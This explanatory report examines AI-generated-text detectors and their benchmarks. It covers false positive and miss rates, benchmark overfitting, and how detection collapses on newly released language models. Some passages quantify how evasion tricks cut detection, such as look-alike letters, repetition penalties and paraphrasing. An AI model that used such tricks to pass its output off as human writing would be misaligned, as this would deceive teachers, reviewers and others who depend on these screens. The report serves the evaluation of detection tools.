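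The model cards for 3.1 and 3.3 distinguish two kinds of test. Tests on held-out texts from the training datasets show how well the model fits, while tests on completely new sources show how well it generalizes. The 2024 table consists almost entirely of tests on held-out texts. In *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, Pangram puts its overall false positive rate at about 1 in 10,000 and says that it varies.

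Pangram 4 gives better evidence of a real gain in separation, because both kinds of error fell. According to Kharisma, it makes 14 times fewer false positives than Pangram 3 on the same million web pages, and its false negative rate fell from 1.99% to 0.34%. A change of threshold alone would have lowered one rate and raised the other. But Pangram 4 also has a much larger backbone, so the gain can't be attributed to mining. General web text was already among the training domains of Pangram 3.1, so these pages don't test performance on unfamiliar writing.

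Outside tests also find few false positives on ordinary human prose, but the classifiers can miss a lot of AI-written text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram 3.3.2 flagged 1 of 5,000 human research abstracts and missed 26.5% to 45.2% of AI-rewritten ones, depending on the field.

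## What do benchmarks and independent tests report?

Many detector makers have advertised an accuracy of 99% or more, but each usually measured it on its own texts, so the figures don't show which detector is better. A shared benchmark lets researchers run every detector on the same texts. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the largest one at the time.

The RAID benchmark starts with roughly 2,000 human documents of each of eight types: news, Wikipedia articles, research abstracts, recipes, Reddit posts, poems, books and reviews. Eleven language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, then wrote a text for each title. The models either always chose the most likely next token or sampled from all tokens according to their probabilities. The open models were also run with a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that the text already contains. Eleven kinds of changes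 meant to evade detection, such as misspellings, swapped synonyms and look-alike letters, brought the total to more than six million texts.

### What RAID showed in 2024

Dugan and colleagues ran 12 detectors. Some could reach the high accuracies that people quoted, but only at thresholds that also flagged a large share of the human texts. For a fair comparison, the researchers set every threshold to an FPR of 5%. This is the share of undisguised AI texts that five of the detectors caught:

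| Detector | All 11 models | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, chat version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originality.ai | 85.0% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 89.9% | 71.0% | 95.5% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 91.9% | 62.3% | 91.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 73.6% | 72.1% | 96.1% | 73.9% | 58.2% | 81.3% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 38.8% | 99.4% | 97.1% | 28.9% | 95.6% |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 | 56.7% | 96.3% | 53.7% | 33.8% | 47.6% | 60.5% |

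Originality.ai had the highest average, but GPTZero caught more text from ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPTZero's average is low because it missed most texts from base models such as Mistral 7B, which continue a text rather than answer a request and which few students used. Open models also count twice as much as commercial ones in the average, because each generated text with four settings instead of two. As with accuracy, changing the mix of test texts can change the ranking.

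An FPR of 5% is too high for accusing students, but some detectors couldn't reach very low FPRs. At every threshold tested, ZeroGPT's FPR was at least 16.9%, Fast-DetectGPT's at least 0.88% and Originality.ai's at least 0.62%. Binoculars performed best at low FPRs.

Small changes in how a model generated text could also sharply reduce detection rates. The repetition penalty cut the share caught by up to 38 percentage points. On news, Binoculars caught every text that GPT-4 wrote by always choosing the most likely token, but only 0.1% of those that Mistral wrote with random sampling and the penalty. Replacing letters with look-alikes cut Originality.ai's score from 85% to 9% but left GPTZero's at 66%. Dugan and colleagues opposed using detectors to discipline or punish anyone.

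### Training on the benchmark's own sources

RAID's leaderboard scores detectors on a tenth of the data, for which Dugan and colleagues keep the labels secret. The scores have risen a lot since 2024. *Tabularis ModernBERT R1*, tabularisai's model card for a free classifier with 149 million weights, lists a TPR of 98.2% at an FPR of 5% and 93.1% at an FPR of 1% on a mix of disguised and undisguised texts. On undisguised texts alone, the classifier's TPR at an FPR of 5% is 99.0%, compared with 85.0% for the best detector of 2024.

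However, 70% of the classifier's training texts (7.65 million of 10.9 million) came from the public part of RAID. The hidden test texts come from the same 11 models, cover the same types of writing, and are altered in the same ways to evade detection. Keeping their labels secret prevents a classifier from memorizing the answers, but it can still learn patterns specific to those models, the newest of which date from 2023. Dugan and colleagues anticipated this problem, so their leaderboard lists detectors trained on RAID separately, though it relies on developers to disclose this. They also warned that developers would specialize in whatever the benchmark tests, even without training on its texts.

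Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, measured how much a match between training and test texts can be worth. They used two collections of answers to questions. In HC3, the AI answers come from ChatGPT, and in ELI5 they come from Mistral 7B. They kept only AI answers within 20% of the length of a human one, then trained each classifier on one collection and tested it on both. These are the AUROCs after training on HC3:

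| Classifier | Tested on HC3 | Tested on ELI5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 |
| BERT | 0.995 | 0.949 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.991 | 0.876 |
| Decision trees on about 60 style features | 1.000 | 0.863 |
| Small network without a transformer | 1.000 | 0.830 |

A network with fewer than five million weights matched or beat the transformers on familiar texts but did worse than all of them on unfamiliar ones, so the first column gives no reason to prefer any of the five. AUROC also doesn't reveal the most serious errors. DeBERTa-v3's accuracy on ELI5 was only 57%, and since it scored nearly all the AI answers close to 1, it must have flagged about 85% of the human ones. The experiment changed the language model and the source of the questions together, so it can't show which reduced performance more.

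A classifier can do well on part of RAID without being trained on it. In *SnapJudge*, a classifier trained on passages from research papers caught 82% of the RAID texts by six chat models at an FPR of 0.1%. Text from these models was the easier part of the benchmark in 2024, and the result doesn't cover the plain models whose text GPTZero missed.

### Three commercial detectors on 1,992 passages

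In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas built their own test in 2025 for Pangram, Originality.ai, GPTZero and OpenAI's old RoBERTa detector. Both declared no conflicts of interest. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, made up of 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage. With a threshold of 0.5, the middle of each detector's scale, the error rates were:

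| Detector | FPR | GPT-4.1 texts missed | Claude Opus 4 texts missed | Claude Sonnet 4 texts missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash texts missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0.00% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.11% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

The RoBERTa detector missed few AI texts because it flagged almost every text, including about 1,890 of the human passages. Pangram flagged no human passages, which puts its false positive rate on such texts below about 0.15%. GPTZero flagged about 14 human passages, but it missed fewer AI texts than Pangram did from three of the four models.

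Originality.ai looks much worse here than it needs to. Jabarian and Imas also gave each detector its best chance by finding, for every genre, the threshold with the largest gap between TPR and FPR. With those thresholds, Originality.ai missed at most 4.5% of the texts of any genre from any model, so most of its earlier misses came from the threshold. The highest figure was 2% for Pangram, 7% for GPTZero and 51% for RoBERTa. The false positive rates became:

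| Genre | Average length of human passages | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novels | 967 words | 0.00% | 0.25% | 0.45% | 53% |
| Résumés | 790 words | 0.00% | 0.13% | 0.00% | 69% |
| News | 460 words | 0.08% | 0.26% | 1.00% | 78% |
| Blogs | 199 words | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.50% | 65% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 words | 0.75% | 2.18% | 1.00% | 52% |
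| Amazon reviews | 80 words | 0.50% | 1.70% | 2.38% | 31% |

These figures overstate the detectors' accuracy because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds on the same passages they tested on. The best thresholds also varied widely. Pangram's was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels. A customer would need their own collection of labeled passages to find such values, and companies seldom publish the thresholds they use.

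### Policy caps

A score of 0.5 means something different for each detector, so Jabarian and Imas propose comparing detectors under a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate that the user will accept. The user sets each detector's threshold to stay within the cap and then compares how much AI text each one misses.

The range in each cell below runs from the AI model whose texts the detector missed least often to the one it missed most often:

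| Cap on the FPR | Pangram's misses | Originality.ai's misses | GPTZero's misses | RoBERTa's misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23% | 100% | over 99% |
| 1% | 0.05–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% | over 99% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% | 97–98% |

With the false positive rate capped at 1%, Pangram now misses fewer texts from every model than GPTZero does, because the cap lets it flag about 20 human passages, whereas it flagged none at the 0.5 threshold. GPTZero misses either every text or almost none, depending on the cap, because its top scores are tied.

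Jabarian and Imas also tried an FPR cap of 0.01%, at which Pangram missed 1% to 2% of the AI texts and Originality.ai missed 7% to 51%. The test was too small to measure an FPR that low, because one flag among its 1,992 human passages gives an FPR of 0.05%, five times the cap. Pangram, Originality.ai and RoBERTa each recorded that rate. Like the genre thresholds, the other caps were not checked on a second set of human passages, so the detectors may exceed them on new text.

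For education, Jabarian and Imas recommend a strict cap on the false positive rate. They expect it to avoid flagging students who only use a tool such as Grammarly to tidy their own writing, but also to let more AI text go undetected.

### Short passages and unequal halves

About 8% of the passages had fewer than 50 words. Originality.ai rejected some of these as too short, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of this comparison. On short passages, Pangram's FPR ranged from 0% to 2.5% across genres, and GPTZero's from 0% to 3.3%. Pangram's highest miss rate was 22% and GPTZero's was 44%, both on news texts by Claude Opus 4. Every miss rate for short news texts is a multiple of one ninth, so the sample was probably nine texts, of which Pangram missed two and GPTZero four. In the other genres, Pangram missed at most 7% and GPTZero at most 20%.

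Jabarian and Imas matched the human and AI passages for length, variety of vocabulary and readability, but the match was poor for novels, which make up half of the corpus. The human novels averaged grade 45 and the AI ones grade 8 to 10 on a readability formula that gives the school grade needed to follow a text. The researchers explain that some of the old novels contain no full stops, so the formula counts a whole excerpt as one sentence. A detector could tell such an excerpt from AI text by its punctuation alone.

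The AI-written half also includes odd texts. In one of the paper's examples of short texts, Claude Sonnet 4 declines to write a joke about people with dwarfism. No human reviewer or blogger writes like that, so the text is easy to detect but still counts toward a detector's score.

The human passages also come from public collections such as Yelp reviews, Project Gutenberg novels and a large archive of news. Emi and Spero trained Pangram partly on reviews, books and news. If its training data included some of the same passages, the low FPR would partly reflect memorization. Jabarian and Imas couldn't check this because Pangram doesn't publish its training texts.

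### Eight languages

Both tests used only English texts. *DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 3.46 million texts in English, German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. The human texts date from before 2022, and the AI texts come from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max. The paper compares 12 detectors, none of them commercial. The best were mDeBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, two multilingual transformers fine-tuned on the benchmark's own training texts.

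Their strict measure is the macro F1 at an FPR of 1%, the average of the F1 for AI texts and the F1 for human texts. If the two kinds are equally common, a detector that never flags anything scores 33%, and one that catches all AI text at an FPR of exactly 1% scores 99.5%. The results were:

| Test texts | mDeBERTa | XLM-RoBERTa | Binoculars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same mix as the training texts | 99.5% | 99.5% | 59.8% |
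| From an unfamiliar language model | 99.2% | 99.1% | 59.8% |
| In an unfamiliar language | 95.7% | 88.4% | 60.5% |
| Of an unfamiliar type | 90.9% | 85.0% | 58.4% |
| Paraphrased | 63.9% | 64.1% | 41.1% |

If the FPR stayed at 1% and there were equal numbers of human and AI texts, mDeBERTa's 90.9% corresponds to a TPR of about 83%, and its 63.9% to about 36%. Binoculars would have caught about 30% of the AI texts in the first row. The classifiers were far ahead of this zero-shot detector, and an unfamiliar type of text lowered their scores more than an unfamiliar language model did. The four language models date from the same period, so this is an easy test of whether a classifier can handle a new one.

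The ranking again depends on the measure. XLM-RoBERTa narrowly leads on the average of the best F1 scores, the measure Wu and colleagues use to rank detectors, while mDeBERTa leads at an FPR of 1%. A harder version of the task adds a third category, human text revised by a model. At that FPR, mDeBERTa still scored 95.8% on familiar texts, but it scored 59.2% in an unfamiliar language.

### Mathematical proofs

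Companies rarely publish scores for specialized writing. For *SnapJudge* (October 2026), Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra collected proofs and prose passages from research papers published before ChatGPT. They gave a language model each paper with one passage removed and asked it to write the missing passage in the same style. With 15 models, they produced about 47,000 pairs of human and AI proofs and 45,000 pairs of prose passages. A mathematical proof leaves a writer fewer choices of wording than an essay does, so it wasn't obvious that a detector could tell the human and AI versions apart.

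They fine-tuned their own classifiers on these pairs, starting from a Qwen model with 27 billion weights. One reads text extracted from a PDF, and another, SnapJudge, reads an image of the page, which preserves the layout of the formulas. Thresholds for an FPR of 0.1% came from about 350,000 human passages per format. On text from five leading commercial models, the detectors caught:

| Detector | Prose | Proofs |
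| --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pangram 4, its own labels | 69.4% | 32.4% |
| Pangram 4, threshold reset to an FPR of 0.1% | 87.1% | 65.6% |
| Classifier for extracted text | 92.0% | 87.7% |
| SnapJudge | 92.8% | 91.8% |

Pangram's own labels flagged one of 3,000 human passages. Resetting the threshold to allow three false positives doubled the share of AI-written proofs it caught, so Pangram's default is stricter than this kind of text requires. A customer who sees only the labels can't make that adjustment. The new classifiers have an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on the same kind of passage as the test, while Pangram's makers exclude mathematical text from their evaluation. But Pangram also benefits, because its threshold was reset using the test passages themselves.

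Huang and colleagues also ran an older version, Pangram 3.3.2, on the papers' source code. It caught 58% of the prose and 13% of the proofs, compared with 80% and 36% for Pangram 4. Test results therefore apply only to the version tested. Jabarian and Imas tested the Pangram of May 2025, which the company has since replaced several times. A school that relies on an old test when buying a detector gets different software, which may catch more or less AI-written text than the tested version did.

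### General-purpose models against Pangram

Baidya and colleagues also asked language models from 2023 and 2024 directly whether a text was AI-written. Small models did little better than guessing, and the best result was an AUROC of 0.909 for GPT-4o mini. Desai and colleagues gave the same task to 72 models from the two years up to November 2026 and found steady progress. On prose, GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, reached 75% accuracy, about halfway between GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5.2. Performance correlated very closely with general ability (0.94), although the researchers did not train the models for the task.

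Each model received one document and one prompt, without web access or examples. It estimated what share of the prose was AI-written, and the researchers treated a document as flagged if the estimate was at least 0.5. The documents came from 24 public collections, including student essays, peer reviews, fiction and the corpus that Jabarian and Imas built. Claude Opus 5.5 detected 98.6% of the fully AI-written documents, slightly more than Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1.

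Carbon's FPR of 0.01%, from one false flag among 9,687 human documents, applies only to English. The collections held 11,689 human documents, but Desai and colleagues removed the 2,002 that were not in English because some might be machine translations. Carbon judged 99.7% of the full set correctly, which means it made 29 to 41 errors. Nearly all of them must have been in the removed documents, for an FPR there of roughly 1.4% to 2%. Some of those flags may be right, since a machine translation isn't entirely human text.

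The two approaches also differ in cost. GPT-6.1 Sol, which did about as well as Carbon, cost $27 per 1,000 documents at standard prices, while Pangram 4.1 cost $376.

The human-written texts in benchmarks are old, so their dates can reveal that they are human. Opus 5.5 cited a date from before language models existed in 9.5% of its explanations of why a text was human. To test whether dates affected verdicts, Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents. None of the three leading models they tried changed more than four verdicts, about as many as when they reran the same prompt.

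### Do companies tune their detectors to the benchmarks?

Anyone can download a public benchmark, so a company can train on it or keep adjusting its product until it scores well. General-purpose models may also have been trained on the benchmark unintentionally. The best check is to use texts that were written after the developers built the detector, or that were kept private until then.

Desai and colleagues tested the detectors on 200 stories that appeared after the detectors' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction, so memorization can't explain much of the score. On 1,000 news articles from after the release of every model in the test, the leading models agreed with Pangram 4.1 on 93% to 98%. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knows who wrote the articles and two detectors can make the same mistake. Desai and colleagues also cite a test published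 in September 2026 by Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, in which Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors on private writing samples.

Independent tests have mostly found low false positive rates on ordinary English prose. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human-written passages, which a coding agent had copied from web archives and scientific papers and checked against the originals. Those passages were public, so the detectors could have been trained on them. The admissions essays in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* are a stronger test because applicants seldom publish theirs. False "AI" labels were rare there too, but if "Mixed" labels count as flags, Pangram's false positive rate was far above the rate the company states.

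Published figures for missed AI text match other tests less closely. Pangram's published false negative rate for version 4 is a tenth of the one Desai and colleagues measured for version 4.1, and it differs even more from version 4's results on mathematical papers. These gaps seem more likely to come from testing on convenient texts than from deliberate tuning, but users who rely on the published figure are misled either way.

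According to the University of Florida's *Watching the detectors*, Patrick Traynor and colleagues examined commercial tools that look for AI text in scientific papers and judged them "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li tested seven research detectors, including Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and RADAR, on unfamiliar types of text and unfamiliar models. They found poor true positive rates at a fixed false positive rate, but because they tested only research detectors, their result is weak evidence about the newest commercial classifiers. Traynor's verdict is harder to dismiss, because outside tests have found that Pangram misses more AI text in scientific writing than in any other kind.

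## Does a classifier still work when a new language model appears?

A classifier learns from the language models that exist when its developers train it, but companies release new ones every few months. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno measured how much detection worsens when a new version is released. The data on Pangram's misses on research abstracts come from this study.

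Nakajima and Mizuno started with 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018, years before ChatGPT, in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They had 23 versions of language models rewrite every abstract. OpenAI made 14 of these versions, Alibaba 5 and Meta 4, and all were released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each model first reduced the abstract to a list of points and then expanded the list into a new abstract of at most 250 words. They also converted dashes, quotation marks and subscripts to one plain style in all the texts, because the human abstracts had lost their curly quotation marks when they were added to a database.

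They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the abstracts of 3,164 papers, with one rewrite of each, and tested it on 791 other papers. They used another 5,000 human abstracts to set the threshold at an FPR of 1%. Between experiments, they changed only which models' rewrites were in the training set, and they averaged the results over 10 random splits of the papers.

A detector that had trained on the version it was judging caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. In practice, a new model's text usually arrives before anyone has trained on it, so the more realistic test is a detector that has seen only the same company's earlier versions. This still worked for 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor, with a median TPR of 95.4% and a minimum of 85.5%. The two exceptions were GPT-5, from August 2025, and Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model that Meta released a year later:

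| Detector | GPT-5 rewrites caught | Muse-Glimmer rewrites caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the version itself, 1% FPR | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| Trained on earlier versions, 5% FPR | 57.9% | 14.0% |
| Trained on earlier versions, 1% FPR | 26.6% | 3.8% |
| Trained on earlier versions, 0.5% FPR | 19.0% | 2.2% |
| Word frequencies only, earlier versions, 1% FPR | 4.4% | 1.8% |

The collapse also affects the detector in the last row, which has no neural network and only compares how often words occur in human and AI sentences, so it isn't specific to RoBERTa. It also happened with two simpler prompts, which asked for academic language or for more clarity. With those prompts, detectors trained on earlier versions caught 6% to 8% of GPT-5's rewrites and 7% to 15% of Muse-Glimmer's. Those tests used only about 500 abstracts, and even detectors trained on the version that wrote the rewrites did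 worse in them.

A school can't tell from a detector's age whether it still works, because detection didn't decline steadily with time. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward. One trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from September 2024, still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, which came out almost two years later.

### The same problem with essays, news and stories

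A rewritten abstract keeps much of its human original, so other kinds of AI text might be easier to detect across versions. David (2026), in *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, had models write scientific abstracts, news and stories from titles, summaries and story prompts. David trained a RoBERTa classifier on each model's texts and tested it on the others. These are the TPRs at an FPR of 1%, averaged over 10 training runs:

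| Trained on | Tested on GPT-3.5 | Tested on GPT-4o | Tested on GPT-4.1 | Tested on o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 97% | 92% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 89% | 98% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 65% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 56% | 76% | 96% | 98% |

The GPT-3.5 detector caught 97% of GPT-3.5 texts but only 22% of o4-mini texts. The drop was smaller for Anthropic's models. A detector trained on Claude 3 Opus caught 85% of that model's texts and 58% of those by Claude 4 Sonnet. In a third test, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, trained a small transformer on single sentences from rewritten abstracts. After training on text from Meta's Llama 3.3, it caught 55% of the sentences by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

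Zero-shot detectors did worse on text from new models. David found that, at an FPR of 1%, Binoculars caught 62% of GPT-3.5's academic texts and none of those by GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini. On stories, its TPR fell from 99% for GPT-3.5 to between 27% and 40% for the three newer models. David suggests this is because GPT-3.5 resembled the two Falcon models inside Binoculars more than later models do. On the rewritten *PNAS* abstracts, Binoculars caught a median of 2.5% per version and none of GPT-5's.

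### Vocabulary as a warning sign

Nakajima and Mizuno suspected that a detector transfers from one model to another when both favor the same words. Two raters compared a sample of rewrites with the originals and noticed clear differences between versions. Llama 4 Maverick used "we" less often than the original in 28 of 40 rewrites, compared with 7 of 40 for GPT-5.

To put a number on such differences, the researchers pooled all the rewrites by each version and calculated what share of the total each word made up. They then compared every pair of versions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If *P* and *Q* are a word's shares in the two sets of rewrites, and *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, then

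JSD = ½ × the sum of *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ × the sum of *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*),

where both sums run over all words. The result is 0 if the two versions use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. Imagine two models that know only the words "show" and "reveal". One writes "show" 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time. The average share of each word is 50%, and the JSD comes to 0.28.

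The 23 versions form 253 pairs, and for each pair Nakajima and Mizuno averaged the TPR in both directions. The rank correlation between this average and the JSD was −0.85, where −1 would mean that detection always fell as vocabulary distance rose. Versions released further apart also differ more in vocabulary, so time could explain some of this, but the correlation was still −0.79 after adjusting for release dates. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors.

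The researchers propose the JSD as an early signal that detectors need rechecking against a new model. It requires only a sample of the new model's rewrites, but anyone with that sample can also run the detector on it and count the misses directly. The JSD is more useful for deciding which of many new models to check first, or when the detector is expensive to run. It gives no cutoff for how large a shift is a problem, and a correlation can't show that vocabulary causes the misses.

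### New detectors that miss old models

A detector retrained only on the newest model can miss text from older ones. Detectors trained on the three GPT-5.6 versions of June 2026 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. In 41 of the 104 pairs of versions from the same company with different release dates, the detector trained on the later version caught fewer than half of the earlier version's rewrites. Detectors trained on the earlier version did this poorly on the later one only slightly more often, in 47 pairs.

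In David's table, the failure is milder when a detector trained on a newer model is tested on an older one. The o4-mini detector caught 56% of GPT-3.5's texts, while the GPT-3.5 detector caught only 22% of o4-mini's. Old models still matter because people keep using them and the texts they generated stay in circulation. A developer who adds a new model to the training set therefore needs to retest the detector on the old ones.

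### One detector per model, or one for all?

Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways to cover all 23 versions. The first, the "union", runs 23 detectors, each trained on one version, and flags an abstract if any of them does. Each detector's threshold is set for an FPR of 1%. If their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. The actual rate was 11.9%, because some human abstracts set off several detectors at once. At that rate, the school with 9,000 human essays would make about 1,070 false accusations.

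Gromadzki and colleagues got an even worse result with 21 detectors, each trained to distinguish one model's texts from all other texts. Together they caught 98.8% of AI texts, but their balanced accuracy of 68.7% implies that they also flagged about 61% of human texts. Each detector used a threshold of 0.5 instead of one set for a low FPR. Training a detector for every model is also infeasible, since the website Hugging Face hosted more than 700,000 language models by May 2025.

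The second option is a "pooled" detector, a single classifier trained on rewrites by all 23 versions. It flagged 0.8% of human abstracts and usually caught nearly all the AI rewrites, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, even though its training set included some of them.

| Screen | Human abstracts flagged | Median TPR across versions | Muse-Glimmer rewrites caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 detectors, separate thresholds | 11.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
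| 23 detectors, one joint threshold | 1.1% | 99.3% | 83.6% |
| One pooled detector | 0.8% | 97.2% | 66.2% |

The middle row shows that the union's false flags come mostly from its thresholds. For this version of the union, Nakajima and Mizuno ranked each detector's score for an abstract against the same detector's scores for 30,925 human abstracts. They took the highest of the 23 ranks as the abstract's overall score and applied a single threshold to it. At about the same FPR, the union beat the pooled detector, but it takes 23 times as much computation per text and needs a new detector for every new model.

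The pooled detector may have been trained on too little text from each model. Its training set was the same size as all the others, 3,164 rewrites, or about 138 per version. Nakajima and Mizuno therefore retrained it on every available rewrite, more than 72,000, but on average it still missed 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pooling didn't help much with future models either. A pooled detector trained on the 11 versions released before GPT-5 caught 26.7% of GPT-5's rewrites, and training on all the rewrites from those versions raised that to 35.6%. Adding more old models, or more text from them, helps much less than training on text from the new one.

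### Same recipe, different detector

The detector missed an average of 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer rewrites, but the share ranged from 10.7% to 74.7% across training runs on the 10 random splits. Of the 230 pooled detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on all available rewrites, 22 had a median TPR below 50% on the same versions they had trained on. Their FPR was normal, so a developer who checked only human texts wouldn't have noticed the problem.

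David found similar instability at an FPR of 0.1%. The study trained a larger transformer, DeBERTa-v3-large, on texts from four OpenAI and four Anthropic models, with extra training on the human texts that scored highest and the AI texts closest to the threshold. David ran this procedure three times with different random seeds, which changed such things as how the texts were divided between training and validation. The three resulting classifiers caught 7.7%, 16.4% and 90.0% of GPT-4o texts, and 3.0%, 18.6% and 77.6% of GPT-4.1 texts.

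The classifiers themselves must have differed between runs, because David calibrated its thresholds on millions of human documents, too many for the thresholds to vary much by chance. David attributes the variation to the small training sets (800 examples or fewer per type of text for most models), the short texts of at most 256 tokens, and the extra training stage, whose many settings had not been tuned thoroughly. A detector trained only on OpenAI's models had a higher average TPR for GPT-4o, 72.9% against 38.0%, but the three runs varied so much that the gap could be due to chance.

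The instability matters less at looser settings. With the threshold set to catch 90% of GPT-4o texts, the FPR of the detector for both families ranged from 0.08% to 0.92%. Among 9,000 human essays, that is still a range of about 7 to 83 false accusations. A developer can train several detectors and keep the one that does best on validation texts, but those texts come from known models and don't show which detector will do best on a new model. A TPR from a single training run may also be high largely because of a lucky random seed.

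### Pangram on new models

The detectors discussed so far are research models, much smaller than commercial ones and trained on far less text. Nakajima and Mizuno also sent 400 rewrites per version to the commercial detector Pangram 3.3.2, the company's default at the time, which conferences were already using to screen submissions. Its FPR was 0.02%, far below the 1% they used for their own detectors. They counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human, so "AI-assisted" counted as detected.

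Pangram released version 3.3.2 in May 2026, nine months after GPT-5 and almost three months before Muse-Glimmer. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites, its best result, and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, its worst. Although these two results look like the same sharp drop in detection on a new generation of models, release date correlated only weakly with the share of misses across all 23 model versions (0.25), which could easily be chance.

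Pangram must also have missed many rewrites by older models. It missed about 32% of rewrites on average across the four fields. Five of the 23 model versions came out after Pangram 3.3.2. Even if it missed 80% of the rewrites by those five, it must have missed about 19% of the rewrites by the other 18 to reach that average. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the rewritten abstracts themselves, whichever model wrote them.

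Pangram's own tests gave very different results. In 2024, Emi and Spero tested the classifier on about 1,300 texts from each of seven open models that it had not trained on. At an FPR of 1%, it caught at least 99.6% of each model's texts. Pangram (2025) tested its detector on Llama 4 the day Meta released the model in April 2025. The detector had trained on text from Llama 2 and 3 but not Llama 4, and it caught 7,334 of 7,339 texts. The model card by Masrour and colleagues reports an FNR of 0.00% for version 3.3 on 48,443 pieces of AI-written academic text, which means it missed at most two.

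The type of text probably explains much of the gap. For the seven open models, Emi and Spero used mirror texts, typically written from just a title. Pangram began its Llama 4 test with requests such as a funny poem about a couple breaking up on Halloween. In both cases the model chooses nearly all the words. A rewritten abstract takes its facts, technical terms and numbers from a human author, which leaves the model fewer choices. Muse-Glimmer's rewrites kept 90% of the original numbers, the most of any version, and tied with Qwen2.5's as the closest in meaning to the originals. The pooled detector missed these two versions most often, but two cases are only weak evidence of a link.

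The size and variety of the training data matter too. Nakajima and Mizuno trained each detector on a few thousand abstracts and one prompt, while Emi and Spero had millions of documents of many kinds. Pangram credits its Llama 4 result partly to the variety of prompts and settings in its training data. But Llama 4 was an easy test, since Nakajima and Mizuno's RoBERTa detector caught 99.2% of its rewrites after training only on Llama 3.1 and 3.3. The same approach caught 3.8% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, the next Meta model they tested. A good result on one new model is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work on the next.

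### Ten weeks in 2026

After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, Ren and colleagues had it rewrite scientific abstracts. Pangram labelled only 34.0% of them as AI or AI-assisted, despite its large training set and near-perfect results on older models. Around the same time, Pangram reported that it caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's texts. Ren and colleagues aren't certain why the results differ, but they suggest that their abstracts may have been shorter than Pangram's test texts, or that their prompt and type of text were unlike those in Pangram's training data.

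When Pangram (2026) announced version 3.3 on May 13, it acknowledged that its detector had recently labelled some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. It reported that the new version was three times better at detecting GPT-5.5 Pro and more than four times better at detecting Claude Opus 4.7, with no overall increase in false positives. Ren and colleagues also found that version 3.3.2 was much better at detecting GPT-5.4. Retraining worked, but the update came about ten weeks after GPT-5.4's release.

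Pangram 3.3.2 has been out of service since September 30. The Decoder cites Pangram's own benchmarks, in which version 4 cut misses to a sixth. If it did the same on the *PNAS* rewrites, it would still miss about 5% of them overall and 13% of those by Muse-Glimmer. However, a ratio measured on convenient texts may not hold for the rewrites, and Pangram 4 still misses many AI-written passages in research papers.

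### Learning from unlabelled texts

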